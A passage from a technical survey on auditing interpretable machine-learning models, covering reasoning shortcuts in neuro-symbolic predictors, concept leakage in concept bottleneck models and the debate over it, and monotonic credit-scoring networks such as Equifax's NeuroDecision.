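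Reconstruction adds a second network that has to rebuild the input from the concepts. If the first network labelled both 2 and 4 as "4", the second would lack the information to draw the right digit. This prevents the first network from merging concepts but not from swapping them, so 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 remappings remain in the red-light example. On the 16 pairs of digits, reconstruction alone left the concept scores at 0.1 or below and lowered the answer score of Logic Tensor Networks from 98.1 to 76.3. It is also impractical for street scenes, where the second network would have to redraw each pedestrian against a complicated background.

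Experts can sometimes add a rule instead. For example, a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once stops a network that correctly identifies a green light from mistaking a pedestrian in the same scene for a red light. The data must include such scenes, and someone has to notice which rule is missing. Experts cannot do this for addition, because any change to its rules would make it a different operation.

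No remedy has yet prevented all shortcuts on real driving data. The overview lists four that researchers have tried on BDD-OIA: concept labels, prototypes, concept labels that a program infers from the answers, and entropy penalties. It gives no BDD-OIA results for other remedies, including disentanglement and training on several tasks.

### Diagnosis with and without concept labels

An auditor who can see the network's reported concepts can easily diagnose errors in them by labeling a sample of images and tabulating the true combinations against the reported ones. The full table is better than a summary score such as concept collapse, which is the share of possible combinations that the network never reports. In the red-light example, concept collapse is 0.5 for the merged meanings, which use only two of the four combinations, but zero for the swapped meanings, so it misses the swap.

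An auditor without labels can start by examining the task, before anyone has trained a network. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides test tasks and a program, countrss, that translates the counting formula into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. The auditor needs the rules and a description of which combinations occur in the data, but not the weights. The program assumes that the network processes separate objects separately, so it may undercount shortcuts for a network that processes the whole image together. The overview also describes a newer procedure by Takemura and colleagues that checks whether the rules and data allow any shortcut.

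Both methods assess the risk of shortcuts in a task, but neither can determine whether a particular network has learned one. To check that, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several networks to high accuracy on the same task and comparing the concepts they predict. If one predicts a red light where another predicts a pedestrian, at least one is wrong. Agreement proves much less, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut. An outside auditor would need either the training data or a developer willing to train the extra networks.

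### Networks that report their uncertainty

If the remaining shortcuts are impractical to remove, a network can at least indicate which concepts are unreliable. Ideally, its confidence would be high for a green light, which it has learned to recognize correctly, and low when it must choose between a red light and a pedestrian, which it confuses. Ordinary neuro-symbolic predictors tend to have high confidence in both cases.

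Part of the reason is that most of these predictors treat the concepts in an image as independent, which makes the sums easier to compute. Suppose the network gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each, to represent uncertainty about which one is present. Under independence, the probability that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the probability of stopping falls to 0.75. Training penalises this, and the network does better by giving one of the concepts a probability of 1, whether or not it is the right one.

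A method called bears gets around this by training a group of networks, typically five to ten, with an additional loss that encourages them to learn different shortcuts. One may label pedestrians as red lights while another does the opposite. Since all of them choose the right action, averaging their predictions still gives the right action, but the averaged predictions are uncertain for the concepts on which the networks disagree. NeSyDM achieves a similar effect with a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on those already filled in. In the experiments that the overview cites, it did at least as well as bears.

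These methods don't remove the shortcuts, but an auditor can use them to identify which concepts to distrust, without needing concept labels. Developers can also use the uncertainty to decide which concepts to label. In tests, this produced better concepts with fewer labels than the usual ways of choosing. Low uncertainty doesn't prove that a concept has the correct meaning, since the group may have missed a shortcut.

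### Foundation models

Many developers now take concepts, or labels for them, from foundation models, which are networks pre-trained on huge collections of text and images. Marconato and colleagues expect this to help, because matching millions of images to captions should force a model to distinguish basic properties such as colour and shape. Pre-training might have much the same effect as combining concept labels with multiple tasks. But they cite studies in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts.

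Language models can produce a similar error without any fixed rules. In work by Stein and colleagues that the overview describes, models wrote both the concepts and a program to solve a task. Some of the concepts did not match their names, yet the answers were highly accurate. Question-answering models can also skip the intended steps. A model asked which city in the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born in might answer "Bloemfontein" simply because the question mentions the Orange Free State, without identifying Tolkien.

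Nobody has established whether foundation models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. The definition requires a list of concepts and a separate step that turns them into an answer, and most foundation models have neither. Auditors therefore can't yet apply the counting methods to these models and have to test each concept against labelled examples.

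## Networks forced to decide through named concepts

Unlike most neuro-symbolic predictors, a concept bottleneck model learns its concepts from labels. Experts list the concepts that matter for a decision, annotators record which of them apply to each training example, and the network computes its decision from its own estimates of those concepts. An auditor can read the list and see or change the estimates for any case. But the decision may also depend on leakage, which is information in an estimate beyond what the concept's name describes. Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always a fault.

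### How a decision passes through the concepts

A common test is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The usual version has 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as black wings, in 28 groups, such as wing colour. The first part of the model, the encoder *g*, turns a photograph *x* into a list of concept values, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*). The second part, the head *f*, turns those values into a species, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). The head is often a single layer of weights, so an auditor can look up how much black wings count towards "crow".

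Koh and colleagues set out this design in 2020 with three ways of training it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define them as follows:

- **Independent.** The encoder learns from the concept labels. The head learns from the true concept labels and never sees the encoder's output.
- **Sequential.** The encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the encoder's output.
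- **Joint.** Both parts learn together by minimising *λL<sub>c</sub>* + *L<sub>y</sub>*, where *L<sub>c</sub>* measures errors on concepts and *L<sub>y</sub>* errors on the final answer. If *λ* is zero, the result is an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels.

The concept values can be soft (a probability such as 0.83) or binary (that probability rounded to 0 or 1). Some models use logits, the numbers a network computes before converting them to probabilities.

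An auditor intervenes on a concept by replacing its value and rerunning the head. If the encoder gives "black wings" a value of 0.2 for a photograph of a crow, the auditor can set it to 1 and see whether the answer changes to "crow". Doctors could add what they know in the same way, for example that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

Interventions on logits are less straightforward, because no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega explain in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that, in practice, developers insert values from the range the network normally produces, using the 95th percentile for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". The auditor means to state a fact about the bird, but the effect of the inserted number on the head depends on everything that training has associated with that number.

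Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of what can go wrong. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which is how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers this. The model may therefore learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change this hidden information, and the recommendation could shift for reasons unrelated to the grade.

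### Odd or even from "is a 3" and "is a 4"

The clearest demonstration of leakage uses handwritten digits. The model has to decide whether a digit is odd or even, but its only concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4". In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image. Half of the remaining digits are odd, so a model that used only the concepts could do no better than guess. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model got about 69% right.

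Lockhart and colleagues ran their own version with a simple head. For each image, the head finds the three training images with the most similar concept values and gives their majority answer.

| Digits in the data | Accuracy with soft values | Accuracy with binary values |
|---|---|---|
| All except 3 and 4 | 67.3% | 50.5% |
| All ten | 64.2% | 59.6% |

The binary results are close to the accuracy that the concepts justify. With all ten digits, the concepts determine the answer for the 3s and 4s, which are about a fifth of the images, and guessing gets half of the others right, so the expected accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

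The soft values do better because they are never exactly zero. Training pushes both towards zero for every image, but each is still a squeezed weighted sum of what the encoder detects, so its exact size varies with the pen strokes. Suppose "is a 3" comes out at about 0.004 for most 1s and 7s and about 0.001 for most 0s and 6s. Both numbers mean "not a 3", but the head can learn that 0.004 usually goes with "odd". Rounding turns both into 0 and removes the difference.

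Even a concept that the encoder predicts perfectly can leak extra information. In one of Lockhart and colleagues' simulations, the points form four clusters at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the correct answers are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The only concept is whether a point lies in the upper half, which doesn't help predict the answer because each half contains both answers. But an encoder that outputs 1/(1 + e<sup>−height</sup>) gives the clusters values of about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, so the head can tell them apart. Accuracy was 85.6% with soft values and 49.5% with binary ones.

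Rounding also discards real uncertainty about a concept, and it may not stop all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues still found some leakage with binary values, as Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues report in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). The safest combination is binary values with independent training, because the head is then trained only on true concept labels. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by construction.

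### Measuring what leaks

Information theory offers a way to measure leakage. The entropy *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer *y*, and the mutual information *I*(*c*, *y*) is the amount by which knowing *c* reduces it. Parisini and colleagues score each concept by how much more its predicted value reveals about the answer than its true label does:

CTL<sub>i</sub> = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ<sub>i</sub>*, *y*) − *I*(*c<sub>i</sub>*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

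In the digit task without 3s and 4s, the true label for "is a 3" is always zero and reveals nothing, so anything the soft value reveals about whether a digit is odd or even counts as leakage. A second score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true labels do.

A model can have perfect accuracy and still have leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that classify computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. Both identified every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept values with the true ones, the first model still answered perfectly, but the second got only about a third right. The second model's concept values were already correct when rounded, so the replacement only removed the decimals, which the head had depended on. The researchers had given the concept labels a tenth as much weight when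 training the second model as when training the first (*λ* = 0.01 instead of 0.1).

Across eight test settings, the correlation between the leakage score and the accuracy lost through interventions ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest on photographs of skin lesions, the one medical dataset. Parisini and colleagues also point out that a model leaks if intervening to correct its concepts makes its answers worse, but that a model whose answers improve may leak too.

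Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed some concepts the task required, and in seven of nine when the head was too simple for the task. A single layer of weights cannot compute "one or the other but not both", for instance, so training may make the encoder compute it and store the result in a concept value. A developer who chooses a simple head to make the last step readable may therefore make the concepts less trustworthy. Raising *λ* reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and very high values sometimes made training fail.

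Makonnen and colleagues measure the leakage of the whole set of concepts at once:

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

One test for leakage compares two classifiers. The first predicts the answer from the true concepts, and the second predicts it from the true and predicted concepts together. If the second does better, the predicted concepts contain extra information about the answer, which is called leakage. An outside auditor could run this test without the model's weights, given the predicted concepts, true concepts and correct answers for enough cases. But the method was tested only on simulated data, and the estimate depends on the type of classifier. Random forests often gave negative estimates, even though leakage can't be negative. XGBoost, the most reliable classifier, rarely did.

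### Why training creates no true bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the training objective, which requires each component of the representation to predict its concept but doesn't prevent the component from containing other information. In the extreme case, the component for "black wings" could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the objective, as long as the concept could be read from it. The task loss also rewards the network for keeping any extra information that helps with the answer.

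They tested this by withholding some attributes from the concept list and measuring how much of the uncertainty about those attributes the network's representation removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed. They also trained a stricter model with an extra penalty, which pulls the value of a yes-or-no concept towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, so that images with the same label get similar values. The table shows the strictest setting, in per cent.

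| Data | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, concept model | Leakage, strict model | Accuracy, concept model | Accuracy, strict model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (coloured shapes) | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday images) | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

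On Shapes3D, the task was to classify an object's shape using concepts that described only its colour and size. The ordinary concept model classified every shape correctly, which would be impossible if it used only those concepts. With the strict penalty, its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes. On the bird data, the concept model leaked as much information as a network trained without concepts.

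The low figures for CUB and AwA2 do not prove that those models are safe, because the test covers only labelled attributes and would miss a model that relied on the background of the photograph.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model with no concept for scales, for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles, and no amount of training can fix this if its answers may depend only on the listed concepts. He considers a large loss of accuracy unacceptable for most real uses, so useful models must have access to information outside the list.

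His main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained model without leakage identified 47.61% of the birds. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed units that could carry any information identified 73.31%. It predicted the concepts about as well as the first model, and correcting those predictions improved its answers.

He calls leakage benign if the representation meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, requires the unnamed part *R* to preserve whatever the input *X* reveals about the answer *Y* beyond the concepts *C*:

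*I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)

The second, localisation, requires the information about each concept to be stored in the component that an intervention changes. To encourage both, he adds a training loss that measures errors on the final answer after all the concepts are set to their true values. With an ideal head, the lowest possible value of this loss is *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*). Training cannot change the first term, so reducing the loss increases the second, which is what sufficiency requires. He has no such proof for localisation, but suggests that it follows from networks tending to learn simple solutions, since reusing the component that already holds a concept is simpler than storing the concept again elsewhere.

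Espinosa Zarlenga also disputes the claim that leakage makes models less interpretable, which he considers untestable unless critics say what they mean by "interpretable". For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in different models. On average, the hybrid and the leak-free model shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as two leak-free models trained from different random starting points (4.45). When trained without the extra loss, the hybrid shared only 2.01. He accepts that the concepts explain only part of the hybrid's decisions, but argues that experts also give partial explanations, and that a leak-free model explains no more while making many more mistakes.

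The argument about accuracy is convincing. The comparison of weights is weaker, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Many tiny weights could likewise change a decision in Towell and Shavlik's DNA network. The hybrid also fails a testable criterion, that nothing unstated should drive the output. After a few corrections, it was more accurate than the leak-free model was with every concept corrected, so it must have used information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga himself cites this as a sign of leakage.

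His evidence from interventions has a similar gap. He notes that concept embedding models leak but respond well to corrections. These models represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and an intervention selects one of them. Parisini and colleagues found that in two of five datasets, the vector for the concept's true value contained more information about the final answer than the other vector did. Selecting it improved the model's answer partly by supplying that extra information. Better answers after an intervention therefore don't prove that the head uses the concept as an expert would.

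### Correct changes that make the answer worse

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that correcting a concept can do unlimited damage even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly, so the two conditions do not make interventions safe. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already written in June that the conditions are not enough without a suitable head.

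For example, suppose a model distinguishes crows from gulls by one concept, black wings, and shade is equally common in photographs of both. In shade, the encoder always gets the concept wrong. An unnamed unit detects the shade, and the head reverses the concept whenever that unit is on, so every answer is right. If a user corrects "no black wings" to "black wings" for a crow in shade, the head reverses the corrected value and the model answers "gull". This model meets both conditions, yet every correction turns a right answer into a wrong one.

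Espinosa Zarlenga's training loss would penalise this model, because correcting its only concept means correcting all of them. For a model with 50 concepts, the loss covers the state in which all 50 are correct but not the states in which only some are. Those partly corrected states matter more in practice, since few users will check every concept.

Verghese and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts. For each model, they sampled 512 orders in which a user might correct the concepts one by one. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the answers on average. But in 91.2% of the sampled orders, the model did worse at some point than it had with no corrections. They then added a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse, which reduced this share to 51.4%. Accuracy was about 78% with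 and without the added loss. Corrections did harm more often when the concept list left out more of what the task required.

The harm was small on average. At the worst point along the sampled orders, the average task loss rose by 0.0054 with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss alone and by 0.0004 with the added loss. But an average over many photographs can hide a few badly wrong answers. The orders were also random, whereas a real user would probably start with the most obvious mistakes. The results therefore weaken the case for benign leakage but don't refute it.

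### What users and auditors need

A birdwatcher identifying a bird is better off with the 73% model, because the partial explanation helps and corrections usually improve the answer. A radiologist might reasonably make the same choice, but would need to know how the model behaves after one or two corrections. The test with all concepts corrected does not show this.

An auditor checking a model that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant needs to know whether it also responds to skin colour or to the camera that took the picture. Neither a list of concepts that explains most of the decision nor successful interventions can rule this out. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this kind of concern is legitimate but sets it aside, arguing that all neural networks can learn such shortcuts. That is true, but concept models were meant to give people a better view of their reasoning than ordinary networks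 allow.

The auditor may still prefer a hybrid to a model whose named concepts carry hidden extra information. Because the hybrid's unnamed units are separate, the auditor can set them to a fixed value and see how many answers change, much as Raman and colleagues replaced a graph vector with zeros. The test shows how much the model depends on unstated information, though not what that information is.

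Parisini and colleagues recommend that, before building a concept model, developers train several heads, from simple to complex, on the true concept labels. If none is accurate enough, the list of concepts is incomplete, and a concept model will either perform poorly or leak. They conclude that the task is then unsuitable for this approach unless more labelled concepts are available.

### Concepts from language models

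Some developers avoid labelling by taking the concept list from a language model and scoring each picture against it with a model trained on images and captions. Parisini and colleagues expect such systems to leak as much as other sequentially trained models, because the scores may contain much more information than the concept's name conveys. Almudévar and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, using 64 attributes generated with GPT-3, support this concern. The concept model removed almost as much uncertainty about the withheld attributes as the ordinary network did (18.5% against 19.8%), and the strict penalty lowered its figure only to 17.6%.

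Researchers can also use concepts to read and control a language model. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the language model's hidden vectors as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They name each feature after the texts that activate it, and can then steer the model by raising or lowering the feature's value. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this benign leakage, because the concept sits in a known component while the rest of the vector carries other information. He cites work from 2024 and 2025 in which steering produced targeted changes in a model's output, and he expects concept-based versions of large models to need leakage even more than bird classifiers do.

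That argument is plausible, but he offers no experiments with language models, and the leakage measurements from 2025 and 2026 described above come from images, tables and simulated data. Successful steering shows that a feature affects the output, but not that the feature's name is accurate or how much of the output depends on the rest of the vector. Much of the output probably does depend on the rest, because choosing the next word in an arbitrary text requires far more distinctions than any list of concepts could cover. A concept layer in a language model could therefore provide the readable checkpoints Yang proposes and still leave most of the computation unexplained.

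## Credit-scoring networks with fixed directions of effect

In a concept model, an auditor has to ask what the network's internal values mean. Credit-scoring networks usually start from inputs that already have names, such as the amount a person has past due, and their designers can guarantee a much narrower assumption, the direction in which a variable can move the score. For example, a larger amount past due can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. Such a relationship is called monotonic. In a suitable network, an auditor with the weights can confirm it for every possible applicant by simple multiplication.

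### Reasons for refusal

When a US lender refuses credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives the applicant a right to the specific reasons. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the main factors that lowered the score, in order of their effect. Lenders call a refusal an "adverse action" and the listed factors "reason codes."

For decades lenders used logistic regression, which gives each variable a single weight whose sign shows whether the variable raises or lowers the score. The reason "amount past due too high" implies that paying some of it off would help, and in such a model it does. A neural network might instead learn that the score falls as the amount past due grows but rises again beyond a certain point, so paying some off could lower some applicants' scores. A monotonic model avoids this problem, though neither act requires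 one. When Equifax, a large US credit bureau, launched its own monotonic network, NeuroDecision, it described explaining the basis for an outcome as the fundamental challenge in using neural networks (Equifax, 2018).

### The condition on paths

A network with one hidden layer computes

*z* = *c* + Σ<sub>j</sub> *v<sub>j</sub>* σ(*u<sub>j</sub>*), where *u<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w<sub>ji</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>*

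Here *w<sub>ji</sub>* is the weight from input *i* to hidden unit *j*, *v<sub>j</sub>* is the weight from that unit to the output, and σ is the S-shaped function that KBANN's units also use. Let *z* stand for the risk of default. A last step turns *z* into a probability with a function that only rises, so it can't change any direction. The slope of *z* with respect to input *i* is

∂*z*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *v<sub>j</sub>w<sub>ji</sub>* σ′(*u<sub>j</sub>*)

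Each term corresponds to one path from input *i* through hidden unit *j* to the output. Since σ always rises, σ′ is positive, and the sign of the term depends only on the product *v<sub>j</sub>w<sub>ji</sub>*. If that product is zero or positive on every path from input *i*, the slope is never negative, whatever the values of the other inputs. For a variable that is only allowed to lower the risk, every product must be zero or negative. In deeper networks with rising activation functions, the same condition applies to the product of all the weights along each path.

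Suppose a network has one input, the amount past due in thousands of dollars, and two hidden units with *b*<sub>1</sub> = *b*<sub>2</sub> = *c* = 0. The first path has weights 2 and 3, and the second has weights −1 and −2. The products are 6 and 2, so the condition holds even though two of the weights are negative. The second unit's output falls as the amount past due grows, and a lower output means a higher risk. If the last weight is 2 instead of −2, the second product becomes −2 and the condition fails.

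| Thousands past due | Risk value, products 6 and 2 | Risk value, products 6 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 3.18 |
| 1.4 | 2.43 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 2.90 | 3.09 |
| 4 | 2.96 | 3.03 |

In the last column, the risk rises until about $1,400 and then falls, so someone who owes $3,000 appears safer than someone who owes $1,400. An auditor who tried only amounts up to $1,000 would have seen nothing wrong.

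### NeuroDecision

Equifax (2025) says development of NeuroDecision began in 2015. The company also uses the method in a credit score it sells in Australia, according to its *Explainable AI for Credit Scoring*. Almost all the published evidence about NeuroDecision comes from Equifax.

McBurnett, Turner and colleagues at Equifax give the most detailed account in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021). Analysts first examine how each variable relates to default in past data, and training must then preserve the direction they observed. Equifax has described this requirement in several ways. Its *Explainable AI in practice* (2020) describes NeuroDecision as eliminating negative paths, which guarantees the direction for every input. McBurnett and colleagues describe checking the slope for every consumer in the sample, over the whole range of each variable.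 This test is thorough but covers only the combinations of values that those consumers have. A patent application by Turner, Jordan and Joshua for Equifax adds a term to the training problem that approximates the constraint, which does not by itself guarantee the direction. Checking the path products in the finished network would show whether any negative paths remain. With 56 variables and, say, ten hidden units, that takes 560 multiplications.

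To produce reason codes, a program calculates how much the score would rise if one variable had its best possible value and the others stayed the same. It repeats this for each variable and reports the four or five largest differences. The industry calls this method "points below maximum". In a monotonic network, a variable's best value is always at one end of its range, so the program doesn't have to search for it. In an unconstrained network, the best value may be somewhere in the middle of the range.

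Lenders can also use Shapley values, which divide the gap between an applicant's score and a reference score among the variables. Each value is the variable's average effect over all the orders in which the variables could change. McBurnett and colleagues show that the choice of reference affects how useful the explanation is. If an applicant scores 600 and the reference is the average score of 675, some variables will usually have positive values and others negative ones, which doesn't clearly explain a refusal. If the reference is the maximum score of 850, a monotonic model gives only negative or zero values, which add up to the 250 lost points.

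### Equifax's comparisons with other models

McBurnett and colleagues first tested whether a simpler model could supply the reasons for a neural network's score. They fitted a logistic regression to the same 30 variables as a NeuroDecision network. Among people who scored 400 on the network, the regression's scores ranged from 348 to 563. For 95% of the consumers examined, the two models' reasons differed in content or order. For one person, the number of debts in collection lowered the network's score the most, while the regression's top reason was credit-card use, which was not among the network's top four. The regression's reasons were plausible but did not faithfully explain the score, because the network had produced it.

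A second comparison used a sample of 200,000 US consumers to predict missed payments on car loans to high-risk borrowers. An unconstrained network with the same 56 variables gave higher scores to people with more money past due. McBurnett and colleagues attribute this to correlations among the variables. They report that 99.79% of the unconstrained network's reason codes differed from NeuroDecision's in content or order, and they call its explanations nonsensical.

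But the two networks calculate different scores, so their reasons should often differ. If the unconstrained network raises the score when more money is past due, an explanation that includes this effect is faithful, and it reveals a flaw that an auditor would want to find. The comparison shows that monotonic networks produce more sensible reasons, but it doesn't show that those reasons describe the calculation more accurately.

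The constraint seemed to reduce accuracy very little on a European lender's data about 45,000 personal-loan customers. NeuroDecision had a Gini coefficient of 0.421 with 30 variables, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, had 0.424 with 80 variables and no constraint. For one consumer, XGBoost raised the score because loan payments were high relative to income.

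### The Spanish sandbox

Equifax also tested NeuroDecision in Spain's regulatory sandbox, where companies try out financial products under official supervision. Spain's central bank supervised the six-month project, which ended in March 2022 and is described in Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023). Sabadell, a Spanish bank, provided three years of data on pre-approved consumer loans. Equifax trained several models to predict default within 12 months and tested them on loans from a later period. The table shows Equifax's figures for the improvement in predictive power over logistic regression.

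| Model | Improvement |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 3.5% |
| Monotonic XGBoost | 2.6% |
| NeuroDecision | 2.0% |
| Unconstrained neural network | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 1.3% |

The constraint reduced XGBoost's improvement by about a quarter, while the two neural networks did about equally well. These results support monotonic networks less strongly than the 2021 paper, which reported that unconstrained networks did worse on later data in every comparison Equifax had made. Equifax says the gains were small partly because the regression was already good and the most important variables had an almost linear relationship with default. A bank with data like this would lose little accuracy by using logistic regression, which is easier to audit.

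Equifax also calculated that NeuroDecision would reduce the number of refused consumers by 25% without exceeding the bank's accepted level of risk. That figure comes from a simulation, and the loans were pre-approved, so the bank had already selected the customers. It may not hold for all loan applicants.

The regulator has published little that supports stronger claims. Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2022* has one sentence on NeuroDecision, which describes its predictive capacity as "potentially superior" to that of traditional methods. The same report found that no sandbox project so far would help the bank with its own supervisory work, though this is separate from whether lenders should use the network. The central bank also published its conclusions on the project in 2022, in a document listed in *El sandbox español y otros instrumentos para promover la innovación financiera*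 (2023). Equifax, which wants to sell NeuroDecision, quotes that document in its slides as concluding that monotonic algorithms "can represent an advantage for financial entities" as alternatives to logistic models. This is a cautious endorsement of monotonic models in general and doesn't certify NeuroDecision.

### Independent evidence on cost

Two studies from outside Equifax measured how monotonicity constraints affect predictive performance, both using decision trees rather than neural networks. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared constrained and unconstrained versions of three tree-based programs on five public datasets. The constraints lowered AUC, the ranking measure used for the recommender systems, by between almost nothing and 2.9%. The loss was typically below 0.2% on large datasets and greatest on smaller datasets with many constrained variables. Koklev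 left a variable unconstrained when evidence about its direction of effect was mixed, so these figures apply to carefully chosen constraints.

In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) examined who gains and who loses from the constraint. They trained XGBoost with and without it on loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform. The constraint moved everyone's estimated risk towards the average. The estimates fell more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid, which made the constrained model less accurate. Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraint should not, in principle, harm access to credit. But it shifts some of the cost to the lender, who would underestimate the risk of the worst borrowers.

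Neither study tested whether the reasons help applicants. *Unwrapping Black-Box Models* (Tejero, 2022), by a member of the Banco de España's supervisory staff, examined how well explanation techniques work on a neural network for credit risk. A monotonic model's guarantee covers a change in one variable while the others stay the same, which is narrower than McBurnett and colleagues' claim that a consumer who acts on the model's reasons will always improve the score. In their car-loan model, one of the main reasons for a low score was the number of instalment loans in good standing. Someone who pays off such a loan lowers the balance owed but may also lower that number, so the score could rise or fall.

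### A penalty without a guarantee

The condition on paths is a hard constraint if the design of the network enforces it, for example by storing every weight as a square so that it cannot be negative. A developer can also write the same assumption as a soft constraint, by adding a penalty for every wrong slope at a set of sample points:

*L* = *L*<sub>data</sub> + *λ* Σ<sub>s</sub> max(0, −∂*z*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*(*s*))²

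In both versions, the stated assumption is that the amount past due can only raise the risk. But if all the sample points lie below $1,400, the faulty network in the earlier example has a penalty of zero. Even if the points cover the faulty range, training may leave a small violation where this improves the fit to the data. A larger *λ* increases the penalty for violations but can make the network harder to train.

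Physics-informed networks are the best-known use of such penalties. Their designers write a law of physics as an equation and penalise the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy it. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Possible Failure Modes in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, tried this on a wave that moves at speed *β* without changing shape:

∂*u*/∂*t* + *β* ∂*u*/∂*x* = 0

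The loss penalised any departure from this equation, from the wave's starting shape and from the conditions at the edges. At *β* = 30, the trained network's output had a relative error of about 90%. When the researchers started with slow waves and raised the speed gradually during training, the error fell to about 2%. The network could therefore represent the right solution, but ordinary training did not find it. In both cases, someone who read the training program would have found the correct equation.

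### Certifying a finished network

Formal verification can show that a finished network is monotonic, no matter how the developer trained it. A program called a verifier calculates a lower bound on the slope over the whole range of allowed inputs. If the bound is zero or higher, the slope is never negative within that range.

For example, the faulty network from the table has slope 6σ′(2*x*) − 2σ′(*x*) at *x*, where σ′ is 0.25 at zero and smaller everywhere else. For amounts up to $1,000, the first term is at least 0.63 and the second subtracts at most 0.50. The slope is therefore at least 0.13, so the verifier can certify the network for that range despite its negative path. The condition on paths is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary.

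For amounts up to $3,000, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about −0.49. This doesn't prove a violation, because the bound combines the smallest first term with the largest second term, and these occur at different amounts. The verifier then divides the range into smaller parts and repeats the calculation, or looks for a counterexample. At $2,000 the slope is −0.10, so the network fails the check.

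A real network has dozens of inputs, and the verifier has to bound the slope over all their combinations. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) use networks whose units follow straight-line segments. The slope is then constant within each region of the input space, and an integer program, similar to the one that selected sentences for the clinical summaries, can find the lowest slope. If it is negative, the developer increases the penalty, retrains and checks again. This combines a soft constraint in training with a guarantee at the end, but the search can become very slow for large networks. The certificate also covers only the stated range and the exact weights checked, so an outsider has to confirm that the lender is using those weights.

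### What a direction leaves open

The direction of an effect is only a small part of what a model assumes, although Equifax calls monotonic models "fully explainable". Fixing the direction doesn't limit the size of the effect. A first missed payment could lower an applicant's score by one point in one model and 200 in another, and both models would pass a check of direction.

Interactions between variables can also make reason codes misleading. Suppose a model deducts 80 points if an applicant has either a missed payment or a nearly exhausted credit card, and deducts nothing more for having both. Both variables affect the score in the right direction. For an applicant with both problems, fixing only one restores no points, so "points below maximum" gives each a value of zero, and the list of reasons omits both problems even though they caused the loss. Shapley values would assign 40 points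 to each. If the model deducted the 80 points only when both problems were present, "points below maximum" would assign the full 80 to each.

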